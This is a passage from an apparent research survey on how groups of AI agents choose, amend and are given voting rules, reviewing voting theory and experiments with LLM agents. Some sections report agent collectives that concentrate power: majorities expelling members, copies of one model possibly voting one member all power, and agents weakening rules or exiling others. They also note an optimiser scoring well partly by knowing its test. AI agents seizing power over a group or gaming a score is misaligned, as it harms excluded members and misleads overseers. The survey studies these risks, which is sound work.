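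Gafni proves that dictatorships are the only self-maintaining rules for groups of three or more under fair-coin preferences and worst-case tie-breaking. The theorem covers all "simple games", which are rules that pass a motion everyone supports, reject one nobody supports, and never reject a motion because it gained a supporter. The fourth rule in the table also survives if the group may consider only weighted voting, where each voter has a fixed number of votes and a motion needs more than half of the total or some higher threshold.

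The theorem identifies the rules that can last, but a group won't necessarily end up with one. If our three voters may use only weighted voting and start from majority rule, they can move to a two-voter rule and back, but never to dictatorship. They can reach dictatorship if the group also allows a rule under which either A or B can pass a motion alone. That rule gives A and B 3/4 each, the same as their current rule, so they might adopt it. A could then make itself dictator with its own vote.

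### Why anonymity changes the answer

With five voters, majority rule can be voted out without any ties. Each voter's match probability is 11/16 under a majority of all five. If A, B and C decide by majority among themselves and ignore D and E, it rises to 3/4 for each of the three. They therefore prefer the smaller group, and they have the three votes needed to create it. D and E lost their votes the same way in the worked example, but here A, B and C need only want to win slightly more often, without any hostility towards D and E.

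An anonymous rule depends only on how many voters support a motion, not on who they are. If the group may consider only anonymous rules, A, B and C cannot propose to ignore D and E. If voters are also equally and independently likely to favour a motion, they all have the same match probability under each rule, so they all prefer the rule that satisfies the most people on average. That rule is simple majority, because its outcome is always the one the larger group wants. Gafni confirms that, for an odd number of voters and with ties broken in favour of the status quo, simple majority is the only self-maintaining anonymous rule under which extra support never hurts a motion.

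Barbera and Jackson had already proved a result of this kind. In their model, a rule is a quota *s*, the number of votes a change needs. Voter *i* will favour a change with probability *p*ᵢ, independently of the others, and a quota is "self-stable" if fewer than *s* voters strictly prefer any other quota. When all the *p*ᵢ are equal and the number of voters is odd, simple majority is the only self-stable quota. (With an even number, the quota of exactly half is self-stable as well.)

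This holds even if everyone is very conservative and favours change only 1% of the time. Such voters still don't want a high quota because, whatever the split on a given motion, each of them is more likely to be in the larger camp than the smaller one, and so wants the larger camp to win.

When voters differ in how often they favour change, there may be no self-stable quota. Barbera and Jackson give an example with five voters. Three favour change half the time, the fourth 3/8 of the time and the fifth 3/16 of the time, and their ideal quotas are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4. If the quota is 3, the first three voters can lower it to 2. This lets the other two, whose two votes are then enough, raise it back to 3, so the group could alternate between the two quotas forever. If quotas below a majority are banned, some quota is always self-stable, though it may not be simple majority.

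The members of an agent collective must therefore be unable to vote away anonymity. This protection must also cover membership, because a "one member, one vote" rule is still anonymous after A, B and C have expelled D and E.

### Koray's theorem

Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, derived a dictatorship result by a different route. Koray's voters rank several options and know one another's rankings, so they can work out which option each voting rule would choose and rank the rules accordingly. A rule is self-selective if it then chooses itself from a list that includes rival rules. It is universally self-selective if it does so for every set of rankings and every finite list of rivals, with ties resolved in its favour.

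*Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, by Koray and Slinko, gives an example in which the Borda rule fails to select itself. Two voters rank five options a, b, c, d, e, and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. The Borda rule gives an option four points for each first place, three for each second place, and so on down to zero. Option b wins with nine points to a's eight. If the first voter were dictator, a would win. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, so when the group uses the Borda rule to choose between the Borda rule and that dictatorship, it chooses the dictatorship.

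Koray proved that when there are at least three options, a unanimous and neutral rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial. A rule is unanimous if an option that everyone ranks first wins, and neutral if it treats all options alike. The proof shows that universal self-selectivity amounts to two conditions from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which only a dictatorship can satisfy together.

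Many rules that real constitutions use are not neutral. A four-fifths requirement, for example, favours the status quo over change, so the theorem does not cover it. Gafni drops the neutrality assumption for this reason.

Koray and Slinko also criticise the original test as too strong, because a rule has to beat even ridiculous rivals that no society would consider. They limited the rivals to rules that never pick an option if everyone prefers some other one. Only dictatorship and one odd family of rules then survive. Rules in that family set aside any option that everyone likes less than some other one, then pick whichever of the rest a particular voter likes least. The approach is still useful to designers, because whoever decides which proposals are admissible also influences which rules will last, as in Artikis's protocol, where some proposals never reach a vote.

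### What voters expect

The fair coin is only one possible belief about future votes. Gafni also considers an optimistic test, which a rule passes if it would stay in place under at least one shared belief, and a pessimistic test, which it passes only if it would stay in place under every shared belief.

Every weighted voting rule passes the optimistic test, even with worst-case tie-breaking. To see roughly why, suppose voters expect a single motion and already know who supports it. If the motion will fail under the current rule, only its supporters gain from a rule that would let it pass, and they lack the votes to change the rule, just as they lack the votes to pass the motion. Barbera and Jackson make a similar point about votes on rules held after voters know what they want. In both models, the votes that matter are those held while people are still unsure which side they will be on.

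Very few rules pass the pessimistic test. For example, suppose five voters use majority rule. D and E support every motion, and exactly one of A, B and C joins them, each equally often. Every motion passes by three votes to two, and A, B and C each lose two times out of three. If the quota were four, every motion would fail, and each of them would win two times out of three. Since A, B and C form a majority, they can use majority rule to raise the quota to four.

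With status-quo tie-breaking, the simple games that pass the pessimistic test are exactly these:

- dictatorship;
- majority rule among three particular voters, with everyone else ignored;
- rules under which one voter has a veto and needs the support of any one partner from a fixed list.

In the last two cases, pairs of voters can pass a motion together, so they already get their way whenever they agree. A new rule could help one of them only when they disagree, and so at the other's expense, which means they never both vote for it. With worst-case tie-breaking, no simple game survives a vote on itself.

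These theorems assume that voters pursue only their own match probability, so they do not predict how often a real group will concentrate power. They show that a designer who relies on majority rule to protect itself is assuming that members hold particular beliefs or that there are limits on what they may propose.

### Foresight and separate amendment rules

So far the voters, like D in the worked example, have looked only one step ahead. Gafni also computed which weighted voting rules would last if voters with fair-coin preferences looked further ahead.

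| Voters | Weighted rules | Last without foresight | Additional rules that last with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 1,683 | 80 | 86 |

The middle columns assume status-quo tie-breaking. One of the 86 additional rules for five voters is equivalent to giving E two votes and everyone else one, and requiring four of the six votes. E's match probability is 13/16 and each other voter's is 5/8, so the five probabilities add up to about 3.31. The highest total among rules that last without foresight is 3.25, from a majority vote among only three of the five members.

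Simple majority of all five has a still higher total, 3.44, but it is unstable even when members look further ahead. A, B and C can switch to a majority of three, and because that rule is stable, foresight gives them no reason not to switch. Gafni has no general result for larger groups.

A separate amendment rule protects majority rule better. If ordinary decisions take a simple majority of an odd number of voters and changing that rule takes unanimity, majority rule passes even Gafni's pessimistic test with status-quo tie-breaking. Any rival rule must sometimes side with a minority, which lowers the group's total benefit, so at least one voter does not gain and blocks the change. Barbera and Jackson reach the same conclusion in their model, whatever the voters' individual chances of favouring change.

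The common combination of a simple majority for ordinary business and two thirds for amendments is less secure. In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, 11 of 16 voters favour change 99% of the time and the other five only 1% of the time. The 11 want a quota below a majority, and at just over two thirds of the group, they have enough votes to adopt one. Barbera and Jackson show that the combination survives if at least a third of the voters don't want to raise the ordinary quota and at least a third don't want to lower it.

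A strict amendment rule, however, cannot keep every ordinary rule from being replaced. Suppose three voters need unanimity for every decision, including rule changes, and expect each motion to have exactly two supporters, with every pair equally likely. Every motion then fails, so each voter loses two times out of three. All three will agree to switch to majority rule, under which each expects to lose only one time in three.

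Requiring unanimity for amendments also lets any single agent block a necessary repair, which could be a serious problem if one member is faulty or compromised.

### An amendment procedure from first principles

These models compare rules that already exist. Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon (2020), in *In the Beginning there were n Agents*, ask how a group with no rules could adopt its first one. Voting on how to vote would require an earlier rule, which would itself have to be chosen, and so on without end. They propose that the agents agree on some basic principles and deduce the rule from them.

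Five principles determine the group's starting voting rule. The first three are that every vote must produce a decision, extra support must never cause a proposal to fail, and the result must not depend on who the supporters are. Together, these imply that a proposal passes when enough agents support it. The fourth is that two proposals cannot both pass if no agent could support both, which puts the threshold above half. The fifth is that the group starts with the lowest threshold the other principles allow, which is a simple majority.

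For amendments, Abramowitz and colleagues add "posterior consistency", which means that a change to the threshold must also have enough votes under the new threshold. If the current rule needs *t* votes and the proposed one needs *t*′, the change needs

max(*t*, *t*′)

votes. Suppose five agents start with a threshold of three, and their ideal thresholds are 3 for A, 4 for B and C, and 5 for D and E. Four agents want at least 4, so the threshold can rise to 4. Only two want 5, which would take all five votes. Lowering the threshold to 3 again would take four votes, and only A wants that.

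This procedure stops a narrow majority from locking in its position. Under plain majority rule, three of the five agents could impose a unanimity rule, which could then be repealed only if all five agreed. With posterior consistency, adopting that rule would take all five votes. But the procedure would not have protected D in the worked example, because four agents voted to lower the threshold from four to three, and four votes are enough under both rules.

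If several thresholds qualify, Abramowitz and colleagues choose the one furthest from the current rule, because no other qualifying threshold would beat it in a majority vote. They also examine a cautious version that moves to the nearest qualifying threshold. Starting from simple majority, repeated cautious steps end at the same threshold as the single large step, and the amendments then stop.

That is a rare guarantee that amendments settle down, but it depends on strong assumptions. Each agent must have one ideal threshold and like other thresholds less the further they are from it in either direction. These ideals and the group's membership must also stay the same. Talmon and Shapiro (2021), in a conference poster, also warn that agents may revolt if a constitution is too hard to change.

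### When the voters are copies

If all the agents are copies of one model and always want the same thing, every vote is unanimous. Majority, unanimity, dictatorship and any other rule that respects unanimity then give the outcome all the agents voted for, so every agent's match probability is 1 under each of them. The agents are indifferent between these rules, and stability depends only on how they vote when indifferent.

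All of these rules are stable if the copies reject changes that make no difference to them, and unstable if they accept such changes. A stricter threshold does not help, because the copies all vote the same way when they are indifferent. A collective of copies that tend to approve reasonable-sounding proposals could unanimously pass an amendment that gives one of them all the power. The theory cannot be used to predict how a model will vote when it is indifferent, so designers would have to test this, for example by offering agents harmless but pointless amendments and counting how many they accept.

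Real agents that share a model can still vote differently. In the experiment by Niranjani and colleagues, all agents ran on gpt-oss-120b. In each round of deliberation, every agent could propose up to two amendments, and the agents voted at once, without debate. An amendment passed if it got more yes than no votes. Two agents could want different things because each had its own place in the game, and they could vote differently by chance because the researchers left some randomness in the model's answers.

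A small amount of disagreement brings back the incentives of the earlier sections, but only weakly. If five agents, A to E, want the same outcome on 99% of motions and have independent fair-coin preferences on the rest, A, B and C would still gain by excluding D and E, but each would get its preferred outcome on only one more motion in 1,600. A model's habits and the wording of the proposal would probably influence its vote more than this. However, the calculation treats all motions as equally important, and the disputed 1% might include decisions about budgets or which agents to shut down.

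### When agents want the right decision

Many agent teams exist to find correct answers, and their members may not care who wins a vote. Gafni models this with committees of different sizes that decide by majority. Each member is right with probability *p*, which is above 1/2, and they make their mistakes independently. If *P*(*k*) is the chance that a committee of *k* members decides correctly, then a member's payoff is

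*λ*/*k* + (1 − *λ*)*P*(*k*),

where *λ* is the weight on sharing out existing resources and 1 − *λ* is the weight on being right. Outsiders receive only the second term.

If only resources matter (*λ* = 1), three members of a committee of five will expel the other two and raise their own shares from 1/5 to 1/3. Two of the three can then expel the third. The process stops at two members, as in the worked example.

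If only correctness matters (*λ* = 0), members want a bigger committee. With *p* = 0.6, one member is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 65% of the time, and a majority vote of five 68%. The stable committee includes everyone, or everyone but one if the total is even.

Between these extremes, several sizes can be stable at once. With *p* = 0.6, *λ* = 0.6 and an unlimited supply of voters, a dictatorship, a very small committee and a committee of 217 are all stable, and the group's starting size determines which one it reaches. At *λ* = 0.9, the large committee is no longer stable. More accurate members also make the stable committee smaller, because a small group of them is already right nearly all the time. Gafni notes that AI tools that improve voters' judgement could therefore shrink the group that holds power.

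The case for a large committee also depends on members making different mistakes. If copies of one model all make the same mistakes, then *P*(*k*) equals *p* for every size, and adding members does not improve decisions. A majority that places any weight on resources then has a reason to expel the rest. Mixing models would give members a reason to keep one another, but only if the models make different mistakes.

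## Experiments with rules improved by an outside optimiser

In the voting models, members compare rules and pick the ones that suit them. When an outside program picks the rules, members' preferences matter only as far as someone has built them into the score it optimises.

### Learned taxes and payouts

Early experiments of this kind adjusted numbers, such as tax rates. In *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), four or ten simulated agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for income. A program called the planner sets their income tax at the start of each simulated year and returns the revenue in equal shares. The agents and the planner learn by reinforcement learning, which means they try actions and come to favour those that bring more reward.

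An agent's reward is its utility *u*ᵢ, which rises with its money and falls with its labour. The planner's reward is a measure of social welfare, *W*. If *τ* stands for the tax rates and *b*(*τ*) for the behaviour that agents settle into under those rates, the problem has two levels:

- Inner level: with *τ* fixed, each agent *i* looks for the behaviour that maximises *u*ᵢ, given what the others do.
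- Outer level: the planner looks for the *τ* that maximises *W*(*b*(*τ*), *τ*).

The planner cannot observe *b*(*τ*) until the agents have finished adapting to *τ*. Suppose it raises the top rate because a skilled builder is working long hours. The builder learns to work less, so the new rate is too high. The planner lowers it, and the builder's new habits no longer suit the rate. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep mechanism design* that when both sides learn at similar speeds, the planner's policy always fits the agents' past behaviour. They compare this to two pedestrians who collide because they step aside in the same direction.

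The usual remedy is to let the agents learn faster than the planner. Zheng and colleagues first exposed the agents to random taxes, and the planner began optimising only after about 30 million steps. Social welfare still swung up and down early in training. If the planner started too soon, it failed to improve welfare, because agents that had not yet learned to work well distorted its estimate of the effects of taxes.

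In the main four-agent economy, the finished tax schedule beat a standard formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez by 8% on one measure of welfare and 12% on another, even though high earners had learned to pay less tax by shifting income between years. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that such a ranking depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on agents being limited to the actions in the simulation. These agents, for example, could not hide income.

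*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer et al., 2022) used people's votes as the outside optimiser's objective. Groups of four people repeatedly decided how many coins to put into a fund, which grew by 60% before a mechanism paid it out. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then trained a planner to win the imitators' votes. New groups played under the learned mechanism and a rival, then voted on which to play again. The learned mechanism won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against payouts in proportion to the coins contributed, and 54.5% against its closest rival, which based payouts on the fraction of their own coins that players gave. The learned mechanism paid almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their coins. Voters could choose between the two mechanisms but could not amend them.

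Later work uses language models at both levels. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a planner sets taxes for up to 100 workers. The planner and workers all run on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and adapt by reading records of past results, without retraining. A longer tax year gives the workers more time to adapt before the planner changes taxes again. The planner reached 62% of the estimated optimum with 8-step years and 90% with 128-step years. Doubling the year again added nothing, because workers had stopped adjusting after about 120 steps. The planner had about 23 tries in the run with the longest years and about 39 in the run with the shortest, so giving workers time to settle mattered more than the number of tries.

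Reviewers may find it hard to tell why a learned planner does what it does. Zheng and colleagues concede that they cannot explain their tax schedules intuitively. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, therefore used a learned planner mainly as a source of ideas for simpler rules. Their simulated agents form a network and share overlapping local resource pools. Cooperation fell almost to zero under equal shares and rose almost to 100% under the learned planner. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule based on how many neighbours an agent has. It keeps poorly connected agents from becoming too poor to contribute, rewards moderately connected agents for contributing, and redistributes resources from the best connected. This rule did nearly as well as the planner.

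### Searching over written constitutions

An optimiser can also search directly over rules in plain language, as in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026). Six agents running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, form two teams on a 6 × 6 grid. One team needs 150 units of wood for its project, and the other needs 120 of stone and 30 of gems. In each of 40 turns, an agent takes one action, such as moving, gathering, depositing, sending a message, stealing or attacking. Every ten turns, an overseer program eliminates the agent that has deposited the least, so at most two of the six survive. An agent can therefore save itself by harming a rival as well as by depositing more.

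The researchers score each society with the formula that Niranjani and colleagues later reused, and call the result the Stability Score:

*S* = max(0, 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C*).

*P* is the share of the two projects completed, *V* is the share of agents alive at the end, and *C* is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1. Because *V* cannot exceed one third, the highest possible score is 0.6.

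The search works as follows:

1. It starts three separate populations, each with room for ten constitutions, from an adversarial constitution that tells agents to sabotage opponents, hoard resources and put themselves first.
2. In each of 30 iterations, it picks a parent constitution from every population. It draws 30% of parents from the elite and 10% at random, and picks the rest with a preference for high scores.
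3. A language model reads the parent's rules, score, productivity and conflict rate, and rewrites the rules. This is the mutation step.
4. Six agents play two games under the new constitution, and the program averages the scores.
5. The program sorts constitutions into cells by complexity and score. It keeps the new one if its cell is empty or if it beats the constitution already there.
6. Every five iterations, the best two constitutions in each population migrate to the next one.

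Separate populations are meant to stop the whole search from settling on one mediocre idea. Two runs with three populations reached 0.577 and 0.530. Three runs with a single population reached 0.536, 0.364 and 0.255. In the run that reached 0.255, 65% of the agents' actions were messages and gifts. Five runs are too few to say how much the extra populations help.

Kumar and colleagues then compared the best evolved constitution with three others, over ten games each.

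| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Human-written | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Model-written | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

Survival is the same in the last three rows, so nearly all of the evolved constitution's lead comes from productivity.

The evolved constitution has seven rules, in strict order of priority:

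1. Deposit any resource your team needs at once.
2. Keep your deposits above the lowest teammate's.
3. Gather when you carry nothing useful.
4. Head for whatever your team lacks most.
5. Give surplus to teammates.
6. Broadcast only when you find at least two units of something useful.
7. Never attack or steal unless someone attacks you in the same turn.

Messages and gifts fell from 62.2% of actions under the human-written rules to 0.9% under the optimised rules. Kumar and colleagues explain that agents who all follow specific rules can predict one another and have little need to talk. But in this game a message uses up a turn that an agent could have spent working, so the finding may not carry over to agents that can talk and work at the same time.

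The comparison also favours the search. The human-written constitution is general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest, which nobody had tuned to this game. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the model-written one in a single attempt. Kumar and colleagues describe the model as having full knowledge of the objective, but their published prompt explains the game without giving the scoring formula. The search had 30 rounds of feedback. Its mutation prompt included questions about whether the rules were specific enough, whether their priority order was optimal and whether agents were wasting turns, and the winning constitution does well on all three points. The experiment shows that rules refined through repeated testing beat an untested draft. A fairer comparison would let a person or a model also revise their draft after each game.

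The search scores whole societies, which probably matters a great deal for cooperation. A rule that enriches one agent at the others' expense does not score higher if the group's total falls. Selection among individuals can work very differently. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated populations in three games where private and common interests conflict. When agents copied the most successful individuals, large groups tended to end up with poor results for everyone.

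### What the Stability Score leaves out

Despite its name, the Stability Score measures how well a society performs over one short game. The agents cannot amend the constitution, so the score does not show whether they would keep it or whether a series of amendments would settle down. The standard deviation between games was only 0.008, which means that the same rules gave similar results each time.

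Rules can score highly even if every agent dies. Niranjani and colleagues later ran a longer, 80-turn version of the grid game, and no agent survived to the end of any of their 30 runs. The evolved rules still averaged 0.458 out of a possible 0.5, because the agents had finished most of the building before they died. The survival term has the same value for every constitution in that game, so it doesn't affect which one the search selects.

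Kumar and colleagues checked whether their ranking depended on the weights. In all 27 combinations of weights they tried, the evolved rules ranked above the human-written ones, which ranked above the adversarial ones. The check only rescored constitutions that the search had found with the original weights, so it does not show what rules a search with other weights would have produced.

The search also avoids the moving-target problem of the tax experiments, because the underlying model does not learn between candidate constitutions and the agents start each one with no memory of the last. This makes scores easier to compare, but the agents have at most 40 turns to find loopholes. In the AI Economist, high earners learned to game their taxes over a very long training run. A similar weakness in an evolved constitution could go unnoticed until agents had operated under it for much longer.

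### Evolved rules against voted rules

Niranjani and colleagues directly compared the two ways of making rules. They did 180 runs, 90 across three environments and 90 that varied the payoffs in one of those environments. In every run, six agents face an overseer that periodically eliminates the one doing worst. One third of the runs have no constitution, one third have a constitution from the evolutionary search, and in the rest the agents start with no rules and vote in their own every ten turns. Each mean score below comes from ten runs.

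| Environment | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid game | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods game | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.420 | 0.438 |

Evolved rules clearly performed best in the grid game and the public goods game. Voted rules clearly beat having no rules only in the public goods game; the gap in the grid game could easily be chance. In the trading game, where agents with private goals swap goods in pairs, neither evolved nor voted rules made a detectable difference. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that a good trade depends on what the other side wants, so no general rule helps much.

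The two methods differed in information as well as procedure. In the public goods game, the search's instructions include the full scoring formula and the fact that the group does best when everyone contributes everything. The deliberating agents' standing instructions mention survival and productivity, but not the formula. The search could also discard bad constitutions before the test began, while the deliberating agents had to bear the consequences of their mistakes. Part of the gap between the two methods therefore comes from knowing the test and practising for it.

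### Did punishment make the difference?

In the public goods game, an agent can spend one token to destroy three tokens of another agent's wealth. The evolved constitution requires agents to contribute all ten tokens every round, to announce that they will do so, and to spend one token punishing an agent who gave less. In the 30 deliberation runs across the three environments, no agent proposed a punishment rule of this kind. Niranjani and colleagues think that self-governing groups are reluctant to legislate sanctions against their own members, and that this explains much of the difference in performance.

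In 29 of the 30 runs, the agents nevertheless voted for a constitution with some kind of administrative sanction, such as a cut in the share of anyone who contributed too little. They never proposed that one agent should pay to punish another. The sanctions had no effect by themselves, because no program in the simulation carried them out. The agents read that shortfalls would be "automatically adjusted" and then decided whether to comply. In Rehm's fishery, software runs the laws that agents pass, so agents who wrote similar sanctions there could have produced working penalties.

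One of the search's prompts lists punishment among the available actions, and another has an evaluator consider whether a constitution resists free-riding and uses punishment strategically, so it is also generous to say that the search discovered punishment.

The agents seem to have hardly ever used the evolved punishment rule. In the public goods game, *C* measures the share of tokens that agents spend on punishment. Niranjani and colleagues report *C* = 0 in every run, but this does not fit their other figures. With *V* at one third, *S* should equal 0.5*P* + 0.1 if nobody punishes. The runs with evolved rules match this almost exactly. *S* is lower than this in the other runs, and the shortfall implies that agents spent about 2% of all tokens on punishment without rules and about 1% with voted rules. Agents therefore seem to have punished one another less under the evolved constitution,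 which instructed them to punish, than in the other runs.

The most likely explanation is that nearly everyone obeyed the order to contribute ten tokens, so nobody qualified for punishment. The threat may still have helped. The rules are easy to read, but reading them does not show which one affected the result. Testing the threat's effect would require running the evolved constitution without the punishment rule, and Niranjani and colleagues report no such test.

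### The public goods reversal

Let *m* be the number by which the game multiplies the pool. With six players and *m* = 1.5, a player gets back only a quarter of each token they contribute, although the group gains half a token. If all six contribute 10 tokens each, the pool grows from 60 to 90 and each receives 15. A lone free rider would end the round with 22.5 tokens and the others with 12.5, so a rule that makes everyone contribute can be valuable.

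At *m* = 0.75, if every agent contributes its 10, each gets back only 7.5, so contributing hurts the group as well as the contributor. The evolved constitution still requires full contribution, which is why it fell from best to worst of the three arrangements.

The scores make the damage look smaller than it was. Productivity in this game is the players' average wealth divided by what a player would earn over 40 rounds if everyone contributed everything. That yardstick, 10*m* tokens a round, shrinks along with the multiplier. Eliminated players also stop earning, and because of them the six players complete only 180 of 240 possible turns. In a society where everyone contributes everything, *P* is therefore 0.75 whatever the multiplier, and

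*S* = 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.475.

If everyone keeps everything, each player earns 10 tokens a round, *P* is 0.75/*m*, and *S* is 0.375/*m* + 0.1. The table shows these two calculated scores, which assume no punishment, next to the measured ones.

| Multiplier | All contribute (calculated) | All keep (calculated) | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.475 | 0.350 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
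| 1.0 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.475 | 0.600 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved society's score barely changes from top to bottom, although its members' income halves, so someone who monitored only *S* would see no sign of trouble. The score is still useful for comparing constitutions at the same multiplier. That comparison shows a real reversal at 0.75, where agents who kept all their tokens would have been a third richer than agents who obeyed the constitution.

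The middle row shows the effect of punishment alone. At a multiplier of 1, the pool neither creates nor destroys tokens, so contributions don't change the group's total wealth and only punishment can lower it. Agents without rules lost about 13% of their wealth to punishment, and those with voted rules lost between 2% and 3%. The group with the evolved constitution did best here because its members hardly punished at all, which fits poorly with the theory that punishment explained its success.

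Niranjani and colleagues conclude that voted rules track the incentives, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the reversal. When the multiplier fell from 1.5 to 0.75, scores rose by 0.156 with voted rules and by 0.181 with no rules. Much of both increases comes from a reduction in the standard against which scores are measured. The rest could come from agents noticing the new multiplier and keeping more tokens, regardless of their constitution. The advantage of voted rules over no rules fell from 0.048 to 0.023, and the researchers say this last difference would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made. Voted rules may have done well at 0.75 largely because they were too weak to push agents into bad choices.

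The reversal also doesn't show that outside optimisation is brittle in general, because the researchers froze the constitution before changing the game. A planner like the AI Economist's can set new rates every tax year, and an operator could likewise rerun the evolutionary search at the new multiplier. Kumar and colleagues put the cost of a search at $50 to $100. It is harder to notice that a new search is needed, since *S* barely changed. An operator would have to track a measure that does respond, such as tokens earned per round, or regularly compare the group's results with those of a group that has no rules.

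### The untested hybrid

Niranjani and colleagues propose evolving a constitution first, then letting the agents amend it as conditions change. They have not tested this combination.

The closest experiment is a variant of the LLM Economist in which the workers vote each year to keep their planner or replace it with a challenger. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly voted each other in as planner, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. In a society of 100, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose sharply when a good tax policy won and fell when a poor one did. Karten and colleagues present both runs as illustrations. The workers could choose who set the taxes, but they could not change the majority rule or edit a tax schedule themselves, so the experiment is little evidence of how agents would treat a constitution that an optimiser had given them.

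A proper test would start agents with the evolved public goods rules and a multiplier of 1.5, then cut the multiplier to 0.75 halfway through some of the runs. The agents should repeal the rule requiring them to contribute everything in those runs and leave it unchanged in the others. Leaving it unchanged could be harder. When the deliberating agents in the grid game revised their minimum contribution rule, they halved the penalty for falling short, added exemptions, and voted for bonuses for members who had repeatedly failed to contribute the minimum. Agents with the same habits might weaken a good evolved rule long before conditions gave them a reason to.

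## Experiments in which agents propose and vote on their own rules

Niranjani and colleagues let agents write laws, but no program carried out the sanctions in them. This makes it hard to tell whether the laws were bad or merely unenforced. GovSim-SelfGovern, the simulated fishery in Rehm, avoids this problem because software runs every enacted law until the agents repeal or amend it.

### The fishery and its laws

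Let *S*ₜ be the number of fish in the lake before fishing in round *t*, *r*ᵢₜ the catch of agent *i*, and *C*ₜ₊₁ the most fish the lake can hold in the next round. Then

*S*ₜ₊₁ = min(*C*ₜ₊₁, 2 × max(0, *S*ₜ − Σ*r*ᵢₜ)).

The fish that the agents leave in the lake double each round, up to the lake's capacity. If the agents take 50 fish from a full lake of 100, the remaining 50 double to 100, so half the capacity is the most they can take every round without depleting the lake. Each agent needs 7 fish a round, so five agents need 35 a round for 12 rounds. An agent that catches fewer than 7 draws on its savings, and if it still falls short, it starves and leaves the game permanently.

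Rehm varies only the capacity:

- **Abundance.** Capacity stays at 100, so the agents can take 50 a round.
- **Duress.** Capacity falls from 100 to 65 in steps of at most 15. If the agents always take half, they catch 50 + 42.5 + 35 + (9 × 32.5) = 420 fish, exactly what they need over 12 rounds. They survive only if they save the early surplus.
- **Fatal scarcity.** Capacity falls to 56, which yields 28 fish a round. That feeds four agents but not five.

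Each agent may propose one law per round, written in Python. A law can change catch limits, penalties, savings, the common treasury and membership. The software tests each proposal on a copy of the current state and rejects it if, for example, it creates resources from nothing or sets a catch limit that would starve someone. The agent that proposed it then has two chances to fix it. Voters see a one-sentence summary and a list of the values that the law changed in the test, but not the code. The same checks run each time an enacted law runs, so the declared invariants hold even in communities that later starve.

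### Survival with and without laws

Rehm tested eight models from four companies, with five runs per model in each condition. One model played all five agents in a run. In the comparison runs, the agents could talk but could not make laws.

The main measure is the share of runs that reach round 12 without anyone starving. Agents exiled by law don't count as starved, so a community that exiles four members and feeds the fifth is a success by this measure.

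Under abundance, 30 of 40 runs (75%) succeeded with lawmaking, compared with 21 of 40 (52.5%) without it. Rehm paired runs that had the same model and random seed. In 12 pairs only the group with laws succeeded, and in three pairs only the group without them. If laws made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability .035. But this was one of six such tests, and correcting for that raises the probability to .211, so the result is suggestive at best. Under duress, two of 40 runs succeeded in each group. Under fatal scarcity, one run succeeded with laws and none without.

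The table shows how many of five runs succeeded under abundance, and the laws each model's agents proposed in their 15 lawmaking runs across all three regimes.

| Model | Successes without laws | Successes with laws | Laws proposed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 4 | 226 | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 5 | 543 | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 | 5 | 9 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 | 5 | 64 | 80% |
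| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3 | 5 | 431 | 16% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 3 | 5 | 316 | 21% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 | 1 | 131 | 61% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 | 0 | 451 | 15% |

Haiku accounts for four of the nine extra successes. Without laws, its agents overfished in every round and emptied the lake in under three rounds on average. GPT-5.4 Nano also did better in the lawmaking condition, although its agents never enacted a law. That extra success may be luck, or it may come from the prompt inviting agents to legislate, which repeats the explanation of how overfishing ruins the lake. Some of the other models' gains could have the same cause.

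### The ratification bottleneck

Rehm traces much of the failure under scarcity to ratification. Agents often proposed to exile members and almost never voted for it.

| Kind of law | Proposed | Enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 1,012 | 358 | 35% |
| Welfare | 641 | 150 | 23% |
| Exile, with the victim named in the preview | 366 | 6 | 1.6% |
| Exile, with nobody removed in the preview | 98 | 7 | 7.1% |
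| Other | 54 | 10 | 19% |
| All | 2,171 | 531 | 24% |

Across all the variants Rehm ran, 689 of 701 exile laws named no agent in their code and instead set a criterion, such as savings or length of membership. A preview then showed the agent that wrote the law whom it would exile. Excluding runs with extended reasoning, agents under fatal scarcity voted for their own exile laws 66% of the time when the preview listed only other agents, and 19% of the time when it included them.

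In Barbera and Jackson's models, people choose rules while they are still unsure which side they will be on. A preview that lists names removes that uncertainty. This gives voters accurate information but also makes it harder for them to agree on a general rule that will make someone worse off.

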